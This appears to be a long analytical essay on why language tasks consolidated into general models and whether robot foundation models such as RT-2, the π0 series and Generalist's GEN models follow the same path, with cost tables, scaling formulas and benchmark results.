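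Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former language researchers about these years. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access to GPT-3 and tried it on the subjects of recent students' dissertations. It seemed to him that work that had taken a student five years could be reproduced in a month. Christopher Potts of Stanford used logic questions to try to show that GPT-3 had only memorised its answers, but after repeated attempts he had to tell colleagues that it had not.

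ChatGPT had a wider effect. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day. At a large conference the following week, people asked whether it would be the last. Thomas McCoy of Yale said that whole types of research stopped being interesting or practical for academics.

These accounts are recollections, and they describe effort more than accuracy. Callison-Burch was shocked by how little work a passable result now took. In 2020 GPT-3 was still far behind the best fine-tuned system on SuperGLUE. Many researchers therefore switched from building specialist models to using general ones well before the general models performed better.

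Some interviewees disputed that much had changed. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen said that researchers had been training on large amounts of text since about 2013 in the hope of improving other tasks. Emily Bender of the University of Washington called relying on chatbots as complete solutions a dead end. The programming and mathematics results of 2026 count against Bender's view as a forecast of what the models could do. Rogers's point holds up better, since pretraining came several years before the merger.

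### A shared format and an existing record

All four kinds of task use text for both input and output, so one network could handle them without new parts. Even Lean proofs and the commands that book a restaurant are text. Tal Linzen of New York University told Quanta Magazine that typing an instruction had become a single interface for everything, which nobody would have predicted a few years earlier.

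A shared format also removes errors that arise between the stages of a pipeline. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India described an early plan for Indian languages in which a general model would work in English and a separate system would translate. But a literal Hindi translation of a math problem about dividing a key lime pie doesn't much help someone who has never heard of the dish. A single model that handles both the mathematics and the Hindi can replace the pie with a more familiar food.

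However, the format alone was not enough. decaNLP used it in 2018 and T5 in 2019, but sharing weights still lowered accuracy on most tasks.

The second cause is that people had already written a vast amount of text for their own purposes. Bommasani and colleagues note that the cost of labelling limits pretraining on labelled data. Ordinary text avoids that limit. Programming is the clearest case, because decades of public code were available. In translation, general models were slowest to improve in languages with little text online. Mathematics fits less well. Technical papers helped Minerva, but formal proofs were scarce, so DeepMind had to create a large set of practice problems for AlphaProof. Conversation also needed new data, but comparatively little.

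### Transfer and scale

Bommasani and colleagues argue that transfer makes foundation models possible and scale makes them powerful. The four cases only partly support the claim about transfer. Transfer from pretraining to particular tasks is well established, but transfer between tasks is much less consistent. Sharing a translation network helped rare languages and hurt common ones, and training on code had small, mixed effects on other tasks.

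Tasks don't have to help each other much for merging to be worthwhile. One model is easier to maintain than ten, so merging makes sense if each task loses little performance. Scale made these losses small, most visibly in translation, where a larger network nearly eliminated them for common languages.

Scale depended on faster hardware, much more data, and the Transformer, a 2017 network architecture that runs efficiently on parallel processors. Samuel Bowman, who checked entries to a language benchmark in the BERT years, told Quanta Magazine that more and more of the improvement came from scaling up old or simple ideas. The scaling laws for text and code gave laboratories reason to expect further improvement from the next, bigger training run.

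Outside translation and programming, the benefit of scale is less clear. In mathematics, the largest documented gains came from changing how a model was trained without making it larger, as with Minerva and DeepSeek-R1. In news summarization and grammar correction, some small models matched or beat much larger ones.

### Prompts, checking and shared costs

A prompt lets someone who can't train a model give it a new task. This mattered most in writing and conversation, where requests vary too much for anyone to build a model for each. Nazneen Rajani, who now heads an AI company, recalled teaching GPT-3 a new task in three or four lines. Prompts also mattered in mathematics, where a single prompt to a single agent produced most of OpenAI's October 2026 results. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody trained GPT-3 specifically for in-context learning or expected it to emerge. Prompting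 became dependable only after instruction tuning.

Easy checking and tolerance for errors both let people use general models that still made frequent mistakes. Programs and many mathematical answers are easy to check automatically, which gave developers a training signal as well as a safeguard. Translations and summaries have no such check, but a reader can often spot a clumsy sentence and fix it. Where errors are less acceptable, developers have kept ordinary programs in charge, as Amazon did with household devices.

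The seventh cause is that many users share the cost of training. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* treats reuse mainly as a technical benefit. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a study of what happens when many systems share components, argues that models this expensive must be reused to recover their cost. None of the four cases isolates this cause. It fits OpenAI's decision to merge its coding variant back into the main model, but OpenAI gave simplicity as a reason.

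### When a specialist is cheaper

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a general model. A company with 5 million requests a year could never justify spending that alone, since it would come to $200 per request in the first year. If the developer's customers together send a trillion requests, training adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why most companies rent a general model or start from a free one.

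The company then has to decide whether to pay for each request or to run its own specialists. A specialist costs less when the yearly number of requests, $n$, satisfies

$$n > \frac{F}{g-c}$$

where $F$ is the specialist's fixed cost per year, $g$ is the general model's price per request, and $c$ is the specialist's own extra cost per request, which is near zero while its server has spare capacity.

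A company might have five tasks, such as sorting emails and extracting details from invoices, with 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens per request. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) lists September prices per million tokens of $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output with GPT-6 Luna, and $2 and $10 with GPT-6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (Popular AI, 2026) lists $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. At these prices, one request costs 0.02 cents with Luna, 0.4 cents with Sol and 2 cents with Astra.

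The cost estimate for specialists uses an assumed $20,000 a year per task for collecting examples, training and testing, most of which is staff time. Running each model adds $8,400 a year, the figure in *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) for a small model that answers about 10,000 queries a day. The last row of the table includes two servers per task.

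| Requests per task per year | Five specialists | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $142,000 | $100 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| 5 million | $142,000 | $5,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| 200 million | $184,000 | $200,000 | $4 million | $20 million |

For each task, the specialist becomes cheaper than Astra at 1.4 million requests a year, than Sol at 7.1 million, and than Luna at about 142 million. If Luna, a cheap general model, does the job well enough, few companies make enough requests to justify a specialist on cost alone. *Multi-Model Synthetic Training* reports a far larger cost advantage for its specialist, at $8,400 a year against $2.19 million for GPT-4o. That comparison is between a small model and an expensive one at 2025 prices, and its GPT-4o figure works out to 60 cents per query.

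The table also assumes equally good answers. If fixing a mistake takes a dollar's worth of staff time, one extra mistake per hundred requests adds a cent to the average cost of a request. That is 50 times Luna's price per request and two and a half times Sol's, so a small difference in accuracy can outweigh the difference in computing costs.

### What counts as one model

OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra as a leader in software engineering, science and professional work, but sells it alongside other models. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) calls GPT-6 a suite. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family* (2026), the guide recommends Astra for the hardest reasoning, GPT-6.1 Sol for complex coding and research, and Luna for focused, repeated work with a clear goal. The models are divided mostly by difficulty and price, rather than by task as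 in the 2010s.

Choosing among them is a task in itself, and OpenAI has gone back and forth on automating it. GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT in August 2025 with a router, which picks a model for each request. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the router chose between a reasoning and a non-reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the request, the tools required, and hints such as "think hard". Users complained, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI fixed faulty routing and brought back an older model for paying customers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI later removed the router for free users and those on a $5 subscription, who got the fastest and cheapest model by default. In November 2026, automatic selection returned in ChatGPT Dots, assistants that keep working while the user is away.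 *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (Sood, 2026) reports that they can switch models between parts of one task.

Reasoning variants have partly merged too. GPT-5's router chose between separate models, but developers using GPT-6 can set how much reasoning a model does, from low to maximum, and change the setting mid-conversation.

A mixture of experts puts the routing inside the network. Some layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token:

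$$y = \sum_{i\in S(x)} w_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the network's internal representation of the token, $S(x)$ is the small set of experts chosen for it, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $w_i(x)$ is the weight given to that output. Gemma 4 26B, for example, has 26 billion parameters but uses roughly 4 billion per token. Training sets the experts and the choice among them together, so this is still one model with one set of weights. Engineers don't assign one expert to translation and another to code. Using only a few experts per token saves computation but not memory, because all the experts have to be available.

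External tools are a clearer exception to "one model does everything". Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, found in late 2023 that the latest GPT models became very bad at multiplication once the numbers had three or four digits. A calculator program multiplies such numbers correctly every time. Tools can also make up for a model's small size. Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on some tests by calling other programs. As with Lean and Alexa+, the general model calls an ordinary program for the part that has to be exact.

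### The case for small specialists

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) make the most prominent recent argument against using a large general model everywhere. They observe that an agent uses only a narrow part of a large model's abilities. Most of its calls are repetitive, such as picking a tool and filling in its inputs, and the surrounding software needs the output in exactly one format. Developers can fine-tune a small model for this in a few hours of processor time. Serving a model with 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

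A company that already runs an agent on a large model can make the switch in steps:

1. Record the agent's calls to the model, with the inputs and outputs.
2. Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples and remove personal data.
3. Group similar calls to find tasks that recur.
4. Choose a small model for each task and fine-tune it on the examples. It can also learn to imitate the large model's outputs, which is called distillation.
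5. Retrain as the work changes, and keep the large model for whatever remains.

*Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for small models, cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that small models could handle 40 to 70 percent of the large-model calls in three open agent systems. It also cites an 8-billion-parameter model, trained to choose among more than ten thousand tools, that beat a 402-billion-parameter model on a test of tool use. Privacy is another reason to run a small model. In a letter that NVIDIA published alongside the paper, Alexei Novikov noted that many financial institutions cannot send customers' data to an outside service.

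Belcak and colleagues concede that many specialist servers are harder to keep busy than one general server, and that cost comparisons often leave out the staff who maintain the servers. They consider the economic question still open.

Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, offer the best reply, which is that the cost per call is the wrong thing to compare. An agent finishes a task only if every step succeeds, and failed attempts use energy too. If each step succeeds with probability $\rho$ and uses energy $e$, and the agent repeats a failed task of $L$ steps until it succeeds, the average energy per completed task is $Le/\rho^L$. Two models, $a$ and $b$, use equal energy at the length

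$$L^* = \frac{\ln(e_b/e_a)}{\ln(\rho_b/\rho_a)}$$

Suppose the small model gets 95 percent of steps right, the large one gets 99 percent, and the small one uses a tenth of the energy. On a 20-step task, the small model succeeds 36 percent of the time and the large one 82 percent. The small model still uses less energy per completed task, but its advantage has shrunk from tenfold to about fourfold. The advantage disappears at 56 steps. If the agent can't undo a mistake, such as a wrong payment, the small model may be unsuitable even for shorter tasks.

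Siraj and Barbati tested this with 15 open models on two artificial tasks, tracking a customer's order and updating accounts. At 20 steps, a model with 3 billion parameters used a tenth as much energy per completed task as one with 27 billion. At 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion used almost four times as much as one with 8 billion. The formula's prediction fell within the observed range for 72 of 88 crossovers.

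The reply limits the case for specialists but doesn't defeat it, because fine-tuning can make each step more reliable. Raising the small model's reliability per step in the example from 95 to 98 percent would move the crossover from 56 steps to about 227. But *AgenticQwen* (2026) reports that open-ended tasks and very long inputs remain difficult for small models even after they are trained for agent work. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), switching an agent from a small model to a large one raised its success rate by 26.7 percentage points in one comparison, for an extra 2.7 cents per task.

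Combining local and hosted models often makes more sense than relying on only one kind. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou et al., 2026) tested nine models on five kinds of call in a working home-automation system. On four of them, there was no statistically significant difference between the best all-round local model, Gemma 4 26B, and the large hosted model, Claude Sonnet 5. On the fifth, writing code, Gemma scored 80 percent and Sonnet 100. In a live trial, using the hosted model only for planning and code succeeded in 39 of 43 cases, the same as using it for everything, and cut the bill from $2.47 to $0.70, not counting the cost of the local computer.

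Most of the savings came from commands to household devices. These commands made up 81 percent of the spending in the benchmark because each call included a list of every device in the building, and a mid-sized model handled them well. Using too small a model was risky, since one acted on 87 percent of requests for devices that the building didn't have, usually by operating a different device.

The local models in this test were also general models, with no extra training for the home, so the result is stronger evidence for small models than for specialist ones. Distilled specialists depend on a large general model to produce their training examples.

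### The seven causes

| Cause | Support from the four language cases | Question for robots |
|---|---|---|
| One shared input and output format | Strong in all four, but not enough alone | Can different bodies share one format for commands? |
| A vast record that already existed | Strong, except for rare languages and formal proofs | Is there a comparable record of physical work? |
| Transfer between tasks | Strong from pretraining, mixed between tasks | Does training on one body or job help with another? |
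| Steady returns to scale | Strong in translation and programming, less clear elsewhere | Do failures keep falling as data and models grow? |
| Adaptation by prompt | Strongest in writing and conversation | Can an instruction replace retraining? |
| Cheap checking and tolerable errors | Checking in programming and mathematics, tolerance in translation and writing | How is an attempt checked, and what does a failure cost? |
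| A training cost shared by many users | Plausible, but no case isolates it | Will enough robots use the same model? |

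## Robot models built on image-and-text models

Most developers of general robot models start with a model that has already learned from web images and text, then train it to output robot actions. They call the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Web pretraining helps a VLA recognise objects and follow instructions, but the VLA still has to learn movements from robot data. In its developer's own tests, one recent VLA matched policies that the developer had fine-tuned for single tasks. Businesses that use the developer's models on their own robots still fine-tune the models for each job.

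### RT-1

A language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, while a robot's hand can move any distance in any direction. Google's robotics researchers dealt with this difference by rounding the robot's movements. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) described each action with eleven numbers: seven for the arm and gripper, three for the wheeled base, and one for switching between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping. The range of each number was divided into 256 equal bins, so the network could choose a bin much as a language model chooses a token. If the hand could move up to 10 centimetres forwards or backwards in one step, for example, each bin would cover about 0.8 millimetres.

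RT-1 learned by imitation. People used remote control (teleoperation) to record about 130,000 demonstrations on 13 robots over 17 months. Training made the network more likely to output the actions people had chosen. RT-1 carried out more than 700 instructions from its training data, such as picking up a can or opening a drawer, with a 97 percent success rate. It had only 35 million parameters, one five-thousandth as many as GPT-3, so that it could choose actions fast enough, at three a second.

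This single model already followed many instructions, but they all involved the same type of robot and a handful of skills in office kitchens.

### RT-2

Seven months later Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, replaced RT-1's small network with models of up to 55 billion parameters that Google had built to answer questions about pictures. They added no new layers. The model simply wrote its actions as numbers, using tokens it already had. Brohan and colleagues also trained one version to write a short plan first. In one of its training examples, the instruction is "I'm hungry", the plan is to pick up a chocolate bar, and the action is eight numbers:

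```
stop     move (x, y, z)     turn (three angles)     gripper
1        128  124  136      121  158  111           255
```

During fine-tuning, Brohan and colleagues kept mixing in the original web data, such as captions and questions about pictures, so that the model would retain what it had learned from that data. For robot tasks, they restricted the output to valid action tokens so that the robot would receive a command it could execute.

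Google ran about 6,000 trials of RT-2 and its rivals. These were the main success rates:

| | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms | Instructions that need web knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 92% | 32% | 17% |
| RT-2, 12 billion parameters | 93% | 62% | 40% |
| RT-2, 55 billion parameters | 91% | 62% | 60% |

The last column covers requests such as moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, who did not appear in the robot data. Web pretraining accounted for most of the difference. A 5-billion-parameter RT-2 scored 44 percent in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 9 percent for the same network trained from scratch on robot data.

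RT-2 did not learn any new movements from its web training data. It could put a can on a symbol that was missing from the robot data because it had already learned to place cans. It did poorly at folding a towel, wiping with one, and grasping an object by its handle. So the transfer that mattered so much in language helped the robot only with working out what to move and where.

Other results from 2023 were less favourable to web pretraining. Google DeepMind fine-tuned 59 vision networks pretrained on internet data to compare them with its own robot model, RoboCat. *Takeaways from DeepMind's RoboCat Paper*, a commentary by a robotics researcher at the company 1X, notes that the best two did reasonably well in simulation but much worse than RoboCat, which had learned from robot data, on real robots. RoboCat's tasks included fitting gears and building towers. Web pretraining probably helps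 more when the hard part of a task is picking the right object than when it is the movement.

### Pooling data from many robots

Each laboratory's robot data covered only a few rooms and tasks, usually with one type of robot. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) asked whether robotics could consolidate around shared pretrained models as language processing had. They combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with over a million recordings from 22 types of robot. They then retrained RT-1 and RT-2 on data from nine robot arms and called the new versions RT-1-X and RT-2-X.

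The arms needed a shared format, so O'Neill and colleagues used one camera view per robot and seven numbers for the movement of the hand and gripper. They did not align the directions or the type of command across robots. The same seven numbers could therefore set a position on one robot and a speed on another, and the network had to learn the difference from the data.

On small datasets, pooling worked well. RT-1-X beat the method of the laboratory that had collected the data on four datasets out of five, and its average success rate was 50 percent higher. It did worse where there was already plenty of data:

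| | Trained on that robot's data only (RT-1) | Pooled data, 35 million parameters (RT-1-X) | Pooled data, 55 billion parameters (RT-2-X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |
| WidowX arm, tested at Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm, tested at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |

Arivazhagan and colleagues had found the same pattern with rare and common languages, including the benefit of a larger network. The larger robot network had also learned from the web, so its size may not fully explain the benefit.

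The best evidence of transfer between robots came from testing Google's robot on skills that were missing from its own data but present in the data for the WidowX, a different arm. RT-2 succeeded at 27 percent of these tasks, and RT-2-X at 76 percent. When O'Neill and colleagues removed the main WidowX dataset from the training, RT-2-X's success rate fell to 43 percent. They did not test any robot that was absent from the training data, or robots with very different sensors and ways of moving.

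More recent models use a format with room for more kinds of body. *From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-VLA 2.0, which represents every action as a list of 55 numbers. The list has fixed places for the joints of two arms, the positions of both hands, the grippers, the fingers, the waist, the head and the wheels, plus four spares. A robot with one arm and a gripper leaves most of these places empty. The model learned from 20 robot configurations, including humanoids with five-fingered hands. This shows that different bodies can share a format, at least for robots with arms. But as with the tasks in decaNLP and T5, a shared format does not guarantee that training on one body helps with another.

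### How π0 produces movements

Writing actions as tokens is slow. Folding a shirt can require 50 commands a second. At RT-2's eight tokens per action, a single arm would need 400 tokens a second. The largest RT-2 model, running on remote processors, produced one to three actions a second.

Physical Intelligence replaced the tokens with a separate network for actions. The company's announcement, *π0* (2024), describes a model built on a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, which had learned to produce text from images and text. The technical paper, also titled *π0* (2024), identifies this as Google's PaliGemma. The company trained the separate network, a 300-million-parameter "action expert", from scratch. The training data combined the Open X-Embodiment collection with the company's own recordings from eight robots. *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025), a study that used π0 on soft robots,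 counts seven robot configurations and 68 tasks in those recordings.

The model produces movements in these steps:

1. The vision-language model processes the camera images and the instruction.
2. The action expert starts with random numbers in place of a short sequence of future commands, called an action chunk.
3. Using the vision-language model's internal activity and the robot's joint readings, it computes how to change all the numbers in the chunk at once.
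4. It makes part of that change and computes again. After a few rounds, the random numbers have become a usable movement.
5. The robot carries out some of the chunk, and the process starts again with new camera images.

In π0.7, a later model in the series, a chunk contains 50 commands, or one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new chunk.

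The action expert learns through flow matching, a method that developers also use for generating images. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\big\| v_\theta(A^{\tau},o)-(A-\varepsilon)\big\|^2\,\right],\qquad A^{\tau}=\tau A+(1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

$A$ is a chunk of movement from a recorded demonstration, $\varepsilon$ is a chunk of random noise, and $o$ is the robot's observation together with the instruction. The mixture $A^\tau$ goes from pure noise at $\tau = 0$ to the recorded movement at $\tau = 1$. The network's output, $v_\theta$, estimates the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. The loss is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over many demonstrations, noise samples and values of $\tau$.

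For example, if one number in a chunk has a demonstrated value of 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and $\tau$ is 0.25, the network receives the mixture, −0.1, and should output 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Moving the remaining three quarters of the way adds 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9 to the mixture, which gives 0.8. When the robot is working, the demonstrated value is unknown, so the model starts from noise and follows its own estimates in small steps, of which π0.7 uses five.

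With flow matching, different random starts can lead to different sensible movements, which helps when there are several good ways to do a task. A network trained to predict the movement directly, using squared error, fails in these cases. If half the demonstrations reach around the left of a mug and half around the right, the prediction with the smallest average error goes straight through the mug. The drawback of flow matching is that the action expert has to run several times per chunk of actions. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from the robot's most recent actions instead of noise.

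Physical Intelligence tested π0 on five tasks, giving partial credit, and it averaged 0.88 out of 1. A 470-million-parameter version without web pretraining averaged 0.31. The two versions differ in both size and pretraining, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. The company also fine-tuned π0 for harder jobs, such as emptying a dryer and folding the laundry.

### The longer prompts of π0.5 and π0.7

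*π0.5* (2025) was an attempt to make the model work in unfamiliar places. Physical Intelligence trained it on more varied data and added a step between the command and the movements. Given "clean the kitchen", the system first produces a smaller instruction in words, such as "open the fridge door", and then the movements to carry it out.

π0.7 extends this idea to a whole set of labels. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, attach information to each training example about how the robot did the task as well as what the task was. A prompt might include:

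```
Task        clear the table
Subtask     put the mug in the dishwasher
Speed       2000 steps
Quality     5
Mistake     no
Control     joint positions
```

Speed is the length of the recording in time steps. People scored the quality of the recordings from 1 to 5 and marked the passages in which the robot made a mistake. The prompt can also contain subgoal images, which show what the cameras should see once the next step is done. Training leaves out parts of the prompt at random, so the model can work with whichever parts it receives.

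The labels let a model learn from poor recordings. Without them, a model trained on both neat and clumsy folding learns something in between. When the recordings are labeled, the operator can ask the trained model for quality 5, no mistakes and a speed that only the fastest 15 percent of recordings reached. Ai and colleagues tested this by training eight models on laundry data, with and without labels, using the best 30, 50 or 80 percent of the recordings or all of them. As they added worse recordings, performance kept improving with labels but could decline without them.

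The π0.7 system includes more than one model. The VLA has about 5 billion parameters, including an action expert of 860 million. A second network of the same design can choose the subtasks, and a third, built on a 14-billion-parameter image generator, generates the subgoal images. A conventional controller drives the joints. Perception and much of the planning now happen inside trained networks, but the system still has separate stages.

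### Comparison with specialist policies

Ai and colleagues compared a single set of π0.7 weights with specialist policies that Physical Intelligence had made for particular tasks. For folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, the company had made the specialists by improving an earlier model, π0.6, with reinforcement learning. π0.7 succeeded about as often as these specialists, and completed more work per hour in box building and the harder of two laundry tests. On six other jobs, including slicing a courgette and replacing a bin bag, it did nearly as well as specialists fine-tuned on demonstrations.

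This is a considerable change from 2024, when Physical Intelligence's hardest demonstrations depended on fine-tuning. But the company built both of the systems it compared, chose the tasks and ran the trials.

π0.7 had also learned from the specialists. Its training data included recordings of them at work, along with many other trials of earlier models. When Ai and colleagues left out all the recordings of models being tested, the new model did clearly worse on all four tests in laundry, espresso and boxes. So the general model took over the specialists' skills after someone had done the work of training them. OpenAI may have merged GPT-5.3-Codex into GPT-5.4 in a similar way. For a company with many robots this could still be worthwhile, since it can train a specialist once and then stop maintaining it.

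### Folding shirts on industrial arms

In one test, π0.7 folded a shirt with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, for which Physical Intelligence had recorded no folding data. These arms are longer and much heavier than the ones the company had used to record most of its folding data. With the help of subgoal images, π0.7 succeeded in 80 percent of trials. People steering the lighter arms often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth to the table, but π0.7 grasped the cloth by bringing the heavier arms down vertically, which suits their shape better.

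For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same task by teleoperation. They averaged 375 hours of practice across all robots but had never folded a shirt on the UR5e, and they got no warm-up. They succeeded 80.6 percent of the time over three attempts each, which is too few attempts to distinguish their result from the model's. They scored slightly higher on partial credit, at 90.9 percent against the model's 85.6. The operators would presumably have improved with practice, so π0.7 matched skilled people on their first tries rather than the best a person could do with these arms.

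The test shows transfer between bodies for a task the model already knew. New tasks were harder. π0.7 could do some short ones on request, such as pressing down the plunger of a coffee press, but not long ones, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. For those, a person talked it through each step. Ai and colleagues then used the spoken instructions to train the network that chooses subtasks, and the robot could then do the job alone about as well as it had with coaching. This method needs no new recordings of movements and is the closest equivalent so far to teaching GPT-3 a task in a few lines, although it still changes the weights of one network.

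π0.7's success rates often exceeded 90 percent on tasks in its training data and were between 60 and 80 percent on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always tell which tasks are new, because such a large dataset may contain similar movements under another name.

### Outside checks

Robot results are hard to reproduce. The 1X researcher who wrote about RoboCat expected another laboratory to get different results just from using a different size of bin. The researcher thought that whether a board is bolted to the table probably matters more than most of the design decisions that papers compare. A developer's tests of its own model therefore need support from independent tests.

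*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, tested multitask pretraining under stricter conditions. It compared policies pretrained on many tasks with policies trained on one, both in simulation and on real robots. The trials were blind and in random order, so that expectations about a policy could not influence its score. The pretrained policies were more successful, were less sensitive to changed conditions, and needed only a fraction of the data to learn a new task. They did not start from a vision-language model, so the study supports training on many robot tasks together but is not evidence for web pretraining. It also cannot confirm Physical Intelligence's scores.

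RoboLab, a simulated benchmark run by NVIDIA, tests some of the π models directly. It has 120 tasks, and these were some of the success rates on 5 December 2026:

| Entry | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Agent built on a language model | 86.0% |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 49.2% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% |
| π0-FAST | VLA | 15.5% |
| π0 | VLA | 5.0% |

π0.7 is not on the list. π0's 5 percent looks very different from its average of 0.88 in the company's tests, and partial credit accounts for little of the difference, since with partial credit its RoboLab score is still only 12 out of 100. The company's tests used robots and kinds of task that π0 had trained on, while RoboLab's simulated scenes were probably unfamiliar. NVIDIA reports that its rankings agree closely with those of RoboArena, a benchmark on real robots, so the order of the entries is likely to be more reliable than the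 percentages. Its leaderboard does not state who ran each entry, and NVIDIA has paused submissions while it revises the process.

The results are also evidence against flow matching being the main reason for progress. π0-FAST returns to writing actions as tokens, but compresses a whole sequence of movements into fewer tokens, and it succeeded three times as often as π0. π0.7 combines the two methods. Its vision-language model trains on compressed action tokens, and its action expert trains by flow matching without changing the vision-language model's weights.

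AMP1's 86 percent is a bigger challenge to this whole approach, because the leaderboard lists AMP1 as a language-model agent, not a VLA.

### Fine-tuning for each customer

On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a trial version of an API that lets other companies use its models on their own robots. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how it works. A customer uploads recorded demonstrations, and the service fine-tunes a model on them. The customer's robot then sends its observations over the internet and receives actions back. After watching where the robot fails, the customer decides what to record next and repeats the process.

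One early user, Actor, runs a wheel loader that fills dump trucks with nobody in the cab. Another, Almond, makes a two-armed robot that smooths the edges of spacers used in its own assembly. The company had a working model after four days of repeated recording and training. Physical Intelligence says some users had trouble with their network connections.

π0.7 can do a lot without fine-tuning, but the company still sells fine-tuning, probably because of the model's success rates on unfamiliar work. A robot that fails a fifth of the time can be an impressive research result, but in a factory someone would have to stand beside it. Almond's task also involves its own robot and parts, which general pretraining data is unlikely to include.

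The service therefore resembles language processing in the BERT years more than in the ChatGPT years. Customers share a pretrained model and the cost of making it, but each job still needs its own examples and fine-tuned weights. Pretraining has reduced the work per task, to four days in Almond's case.

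## Robot models trained from the start on physical work

Generalist, a Californian start-up, trains its robot models on recordings of people doing physical work instead of starting with a model that has already learned from the web. Its GEN-1.5 model, released in August 2026, can attempt a simple task after one demonstration lasting a few seconds, with no change to its weights. This ability, called in-context learning, also made GPT-3 stand out among language models. GEN-1.5 succeeded 59 percent of the time on ten short tasks, some of which may have resembled work in its training data. Generalist still uses fine-tuning to get higher success rates.

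### Recording people at work

The pretraining data comes from people using cheap wearable devices, including pairs of handheld grippers that record video and motion. Someone might use them to peel potatoes at home or thread bolts in a factory. A robot model has to learn to produce exact movements, which an ordinary video of the same job would not record. Generalist also argues that this method captures faster, more fluid movement than teleoperation, in which operators can't feel what the robot touches, often see it poorly and have to cope with delays.

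By November 2025 the company had 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. By April 2026 it had more than half a million hours, or about 57 years. At first it listed robots among its sources, but it later said its base models had trained on no robot data.

Generalist trained about 99 percent of the parameters in GEN-1, its April 2026 model, from scratch. The company, whose staff helped invent vision-language-action models (VLAs), calls vision-language pretraining a "crutch" for a field that has too little physical data of its own. Training from scratch also lets the company design the whole network for physical work, without inheriting decisions made for chatbots.

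Web pretraining greatly helped RT-2 in unfamiliar conditions, which seems to contradict this, but Google had far less robot data than Generalist has now. Codex may be the better precedent, because it had plenty of code to learn from and starting from GPT-3's weights did not improve its final performance. Generalist did not compare GEN-1 with a version built on a vision-language model, so its choice is plausible but unproven. A model with little web training presumably also lacks some of the general knowledge that helped RT-2 find the picture of Taylor Swift.

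### GEN-0's scaling law

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, reports an attempt to find scaling laws for robots. The company pretrained models on different amounts of data, then fine-tuned each of them on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. It measured how far each model's predicted next action was from what the person in the recording did. More pretraining reduced the error on all 16 sets, following the formula

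$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}$$

where $D$ is the number of recorded movements used in pretraining, $L$ is the prediction error after fine-tuning, and $D_c$ and $\alpha_D$ are constants fitted to the results. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for language has the same form, with model size in place of data. If $\alpha_D$ were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would cut the error by about 21 percent. Generalist uses such estimates to tell customers roughly how much more data a job needs. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it has no floor. Two people fold the same shirt differently, so some error will remain however much data a model has.

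The company also ran blind comparisons on real robots, because a model with lower prediction error may still fail at the task. Success rates rose with more pretraining when the models had only 5.6 hours of task data for fine-tuning. The best results, up to 99 percent, needed the full pretraining data and more than 550 hours of task data.

Generalist also claims to have found a minimum size for models of this kind. Its models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in pretraining, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Researchers had seen the same plateau in language models at around 10 million parameters. The company suggests that physical skill therefore needs a much larger network than language does before more data helps.

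The threshold is uncertain because the company reported no model sizes between 1 and 6 billion parameters, and the results come from one family of models on one company's data. They may show only that a small network can't make use of a very large dataset, which would fit the Chinchilla finding that model size and data should grow together.

### GEN-1

With GEN-1, Generalist reported success rates of 99 percent on three tasks after fine-tuning on about an hour of robot data for each:

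| | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
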